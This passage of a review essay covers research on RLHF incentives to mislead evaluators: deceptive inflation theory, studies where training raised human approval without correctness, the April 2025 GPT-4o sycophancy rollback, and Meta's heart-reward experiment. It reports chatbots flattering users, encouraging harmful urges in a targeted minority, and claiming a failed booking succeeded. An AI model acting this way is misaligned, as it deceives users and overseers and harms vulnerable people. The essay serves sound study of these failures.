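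Suppose that, before training, the agent produces working installations 10% of the time, hidden failures 20% and visible failures 70%. With the penalty constant $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy almost never produces a visible failure, and it keeps the one-to-two ratio of working installations to hidden failures, which both leave clean logs. The average score rises from 0.6 to 2, while the average true value falls from −0.4 to −1.33.

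The loss comes from the evaluator's mistaken belief about clean logs, only a third of which come from working installations. If the agent had started with 30% working installations and 10% hidden failures, her belief would have been correct, and the same training would have raised the true value from 0.8 to 2. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value are equal when the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, a case they call unrealistic. Even a belief that is correct at the start may become wrong, because training changes the policy. If the reward model happens to overrate hidden failures by a further half point, the ideal policy produces them 98% of the time, even with the 30% and 10% starting mix.

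Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the truly optimal policy and increases the evaluator's overestimate of its work. "Deceptive" refers to the resulting false belief and doesn't require intent. In overjustification, the policy gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much performance to do so. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if a policy looks optimal to the evaluator but isn't, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal to her, the first policy must do at least one of these. The theorem doesn't imply that the policy that looks optimal always differs from the one that is.

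Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. In four simulated cases with an artificial evaluator, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took her exact beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. But her choices may not contain the missing information. In the installation example, developers could learn from them only that clean logs are worth 2 on average. She would make the same choices if a working installation were worth 1 and a hidden failure were worth 5.

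The theory assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, so it separates lack of access from disagreement. It also assumes that she calculates expected values, which people don't do. Lang and colleagues expect the problems with real evaluators to be at least as bad.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured real people's approval on two tasks where the researchers could also check the answers. In the first, which used the collection of long texts from the debate experiments, a chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice in writing. In the second, another chatbot wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average. Both chatbots had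 seven billion parameters.

The researchers trained the reading chatbot against two different reward models:

- The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Those judges had no time limit but never saw the text.
- The general one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers.

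The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated hurried evaluators. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and true correctness.

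The time-limited evaluators measured the result of training and supplied none of these rewards. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to review the passage, the question and the chatbot's output. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the chatbot's outputs for 250 questions, both before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Approval means an evaluator was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

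| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | −1.8 points | Little change | Little change |
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7%, rising to 70.2% | 41.0%, rising to 65.1% | 29.6%, rising to 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken | 40.8%, rising to 48.2% | 42.9%, rising to 58.5% | 31.3%, rising to 45.7% |

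The third row covers only questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The 58.5% in the last row is worse than guessing between two answers. That comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators, because "not sure" counted as disagreeing with the chatbot, which made it a mistake whenever the chatbot was right.

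Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the chatbot was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The evaluators also tried as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the chatbot, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of 0.049 from ten evaluators, compared with 0.003 for each of the reading results.

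Wen and colleagues also trained chatbots directly on correctness. They rewarded the reading chatbot only for choosing the right answer, and the programming chatbot only when its program passed every test. Correctness went up, while approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, so how much reinforcement learning increases wrongful approval depends on the reward.

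### A reward model without the story

The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. During training, a 482-token limit meant that the chatbot received only the opening of each story. The critics had the language model GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that about 87% of the cut stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

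Under these conditions, the chatbot could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. In the critics' own runs with the original code, the trained chatbot gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before this training, it already answered B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, changing the conditions:

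| Model and prompts | Access to the story | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | Opening only for the chatbot, none for the reward model | Fell slightly |
| Newer (Llama 3.1, reasoning before answering) | Opening only for the chatbot, none for the reward model | Stayed near chance |
| Newer (Llama 3.1, reasoning before answering) | Full story for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |

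The last two rows use the same model and prompts, so the rise to 72% must come largely from access to the story. But the chatbot and the reward model got the story at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The critics conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared in the middle row, because accuracy no longer fell. That conclusion depends on a narrow definition in which accuracy has to fall. They note that the proxy reward increased over training, and if failure to improve also counts, a proxy that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still reward hacking.

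They had a small computing budget and didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. They don't dispute that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, and they say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They object to the claim that this experiment shows it happening in a standard RLHF pipeline. Other papers have accepted that claim. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) presents the 9.4-point rise in approval and 1.8-point fall in correctness as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF.

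In a reply published with the critics' longer version, Wen and colleagues say they left the passages out deliberately. They argue that a person with little time can't check a long text against every argument, so a reward model without the text simulates realistic supervision. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never rewarded the chatbot for deceiving people. The critics answer that the paper mentions neither choice, which is nearly right. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the chatbot's inputs, so a reader couldn't have learned from it which of them saw the passage.

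A reward model that never receives the text is more limited than a hurried person who can search it. In the earlier reading experiments, judges with 90 seconds and the full text still chose the right answer about two thirds of the time because they could search for evidence. Without the text, even perfect labels could not have taught the reward model to check an argument against the story. Although the reading experiment is good evidence that a policy can raise people's approval without becoming more accurate, it is therefore poor evidence that hurried labels were the reason.

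The programming experiment has milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think this may have affected the programs' style, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. Here the reward did depend on the program's behaviour, and it was flawed in a similar way to real evaluators, who also ran only a few easy tests. But the reward came from a rule rather than from evaluators' labels, so the experiment omits the step in which a reward model learns from people who make mistakes.

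### Time, skill and warning signs

Wen and colleagues kept the time limit for each task the same before and after the chatbot was trained, so the limit can't by itself explain why evaluators made more mistakes afterwards. It may well have affected how many more they made. Evaluators used all the time they had, and three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of a typical passage. It is unclear whether the trained chatbot would still have won extra approval from someone with half an hour.

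The choice of evaluators could bias the result either way. Specialists would probably have caught more errors. But the researchers had dismissed 10 of 45 readers after a practice round, especially those who agreed blindly with the chatbot, and half of the 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. People who label data without such screening might accept more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study evaluators of differing ability, and that they asked only whether an output was correct. More detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

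*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap with a different measure of quality. After RLHF, more than 80% of a chatbot's responses received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language the study tracked also became more common on a benchmark about shopping advice. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, they rose by 4% to 10%. The study counted misleading language instead of wrong answers, so its figures aren't comparable with those for reading and programming.

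Developers may not notice the gap if their own checks share the evaluators' weaknesses. Wen and colleagues point out that a developer who reads a few outputs also has limited time. They tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. The probe separated good outputs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the chatbot trained with RLHF.

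Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the preference labels for models of different sizes. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the reward models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer. If corrupting a label means flipping it at random, that range is about what we would expect, because flipping a quarter of the labels halves the preferred answer's lead but leaves it ahead. Wu also secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, and they missed 91% of the swaps, so asking evaluators to review their own labels may not expose many mistakes.

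### A comparison that would isolate the evaluators

To find out how much the evaluators' qualifications matter, researchers could have two groups label the same outputs under the same instructions, giving one group three minutes per output and the other an hour. (A separate experiment could vary specialist knowledge or access to documents instead.) The researchers would fit a reward model to each set of labels, give both reward models the full passage, and train a copy of the same chatbot against each. Hurried evaluators would then record their approval of the two trained chatbots, and careful readers would check which answers were correct. If approval exceeded correctness only after training on the hurried labels, haste would be the cause. If it did so in both cases, the cause would be at least partly in the reward model or the training.

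Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues ran this experiment, though both came close. In the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit, so training on correctness resembled training on the approval of better-equipped evaluators. But that training used no learned reward model, and it rewarded only the choice of answer, regardless of the argument. The critics' runs changed the information given to the reward model but kept the human labels unchanged. OpenAI did improve the evaluators' view by adding white lines, but gave no measurements.

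The closest match is the rubric experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same medical chatbot with a weaker AI judge and with a stronger one. The questions and criteria were the same, and quality fell less with the stronger judge, which is direct evidence that a better evaluator reduces reward hacking. But the judges scored answers during training, so no reward model was trained on their verdicts.

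Evaluators could also know more if they judged later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulated hindsight to reduce misalignment in RLHF. In the installation example, an evaluator who learned a week later that the program had never worked would no longer rate the two clean logs equally.

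## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: user approval as a reward

People who rate a chatbot's answer during a conversation usually don't know yet how its advice will turn out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and ChatGPT wrote them.

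OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread about it on the company's forum. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and gives most of the detail.

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

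The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

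The two accounts differ slightly on the ratings. The first describes them as a routine part of shaping a model's behaviour, while the second lists the thumbs signal as new in this update. OpenAI may have used ratings in another form before, but neither account explains the difference.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, with generally good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called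 this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people use the chatbot. Training had rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the tests were weak evidence that it had improved in any other way, a problem OpenAI doesn't mention.

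### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A user might tell ChatGPT that she left cooked rice out overnight but is sure that reheating will make it safe. If the chatbot agreed and praised her for not wasting food, she might click thumbs-up. Her click would record that the answer pleased her, but not whether it was true, because she doesn't know, or whether she was ill the next day. She would also have seen only one answer, so she would have no correction to compare it with.

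A company that adds such ratings to its other reward signals has to decide how much weight to give them, and that weight can determine which answer the chatbot favors. OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above the agreeing answer, and the user-feedback signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. If user feedback has 30% of the total weight, the correction leads by $0.7\times1-0.3\times2=0.1$. At 40%, the agreeing answer leads by $0.4\times2-0.6\times1=0.2$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a chatbot that was initially equally likely to give either answer, the ideal policy at 30% corrects the user 2.7 times as often as it agrees. At 40%, it agrees 7.4 times as often as it corrects, even though the primary signal is just as accurate.

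OpenAI doesn't sort its explanation into the three proposed causes, so linking them takes some inference.

| What OpenAI reported | Closest cause | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| It focused too much on short-term feedback | Rating criteria | That the fault lay in what a rating measures |
| User feedback can favour agreeable answers | Evaluator qualification | That users favour them because they can't check them |
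| One default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users | Task subjectivity | That differing tastes contributed to the sycophancy |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal | None of the three | Nothing, but OpenAI gives this as its belief, without measurements |

Of the three root causes, limited rating criteria have the closest link to this case, because OpenAI says it failed to account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Underqualified evaluators could plausibly explain failures on factual questions, but someone can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. The case for subjectivity is weakest, because OpenAI mentions users' different preferences only as a reason to offer more personalisation.

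### How often people and reward models prefer agreement

There was evidence before the update that preference data reward agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of being preferred, although no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers.

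The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that convincingly agreed with each one against answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers also judged each pair, without internet access, so they had to rely on what they already knew. They too tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

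The 95% figure overstates the appeal of agreement, because the plain corrections gave no details, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. The explained corrections make for a fairer comparison. However, Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers to be more reliable because they were judging somebody else's misconception, whereas a ChatGPT user who rates a correction has just been told that she is wrong.

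During reinforcement learning with this reward model, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked the text, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another chatbot, that chatbot repeated users' mistakes less often and was less likely to change its factual answers to suit the user.

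In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs. The ideal policy weights an answer with score $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the average weight is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the constant used here.) When the KL penalty is strong, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can decide the result.

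For example, suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. All corrections score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score −0.1, and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 0.5. Agreeing answers average −0.04, so a developer who compared the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. But with $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy agrees 79% of the time, nearly always in the charming way.

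How much training amplifies agreement also depends on the original chatbot. If it almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop it rising above its starting level. They also attribute any systematic bias in a learned reward to raters' preferences, but a reward model can learn a misleading cue even from correct labels.

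### Training on users' reactions

A live experiment at Meta isolates the effect of a user-approval reward better than OpenAI's accounts do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this prediction. The rewards for helpfulness and safety kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

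| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the score's share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI believes its own primary signal lost influence in a similar way.

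The "bye" habit arose because people often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish or just "ok". Both versions trained for hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Answer length hardly changed, so the familiar preference for longer answers does not explain these changes.

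Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or the accuracy of the three versions, but they found that the heart-predicting reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so training the chatbot with it did little to reward accuracy.

Average reactions can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them to act on it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background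 information and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An A/B test that averaged over all users would barely show the difference.

In another simulation, a ticket-booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure earned worse ratings. These users lacked information, like evaluators who see only a clean log. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users' weaknesses themselves, so the experiments show what training can exploit, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on existing sycophancy tests, which suggests that adding such a test before release wouldn't catch every problem.

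### Sycophancy without user ratings

Results also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring it and points out that researchers don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

Two of these behaviours seem to have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, from five families at successive stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and either put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question or objected after the model had answered.

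Every base model, trained only to predict text, shifted towards a claim placed before the question, and it shifted more when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give in to objections mostly appeared after this initial training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models generally kept their correct answers, while the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

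This tendency was already present after supervised finetuning, before any preference training. That training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Sycophancy can therefore have sources other than human approval, and a reward based on user ratings may strengthen a tendency the model already has.

Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer when a user's claim shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. For example, if a correct answer leads by 2 units and the claim shifts the balance by 3, the model changes its answer. If further training raises the lead to 6 and the shift to 4, the model keeps its answer, although the claim now influences it more. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made every model family they tested less likely to change its answers, which also makes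 wrong answers harder to correct. They didn't test OpenAI's models, and their multiple-choice questions don't cover the flattery and emotional validation that led OpenAI to withdraw its update.

### What one withdrawn update can establish

The incident is good evidence that a model can do well with users in an A/B test and still behave in a way that its developer rejects, but much weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the reason. OpenAI made several changes at once and rolled them all back together, and neither of its accounts includes a controlled comparison that would separate their effects. OpenAI could have measured the effect of user ratings by training two copies of the model that differed only in the thumbs signal, as Meta did with hearts, and testing both for sycophancy. If the ratings caused sycophancy only in combination with memory or the newer data, OpenAI would have needed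 to test versions with each combination.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised concern testing. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and flaws in personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer for an earlier trial phase. A fair check of these measures would be to run the same sycophancy tests on the withdrawn version and later ones, using long personal conversations as well as factual questions.

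OpenAI said it would train models more explicitly to avoid sycophancy and revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise in either account to stop using ratings as a reward. Longer-term feedback would help when users later discover that the advice was bad. It would help less if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people keep using ChatGPT. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, so rewarding continued use could favour the same warm tone. A user who never connects her illness with the reheated rice may also stay satisfied with the answer.
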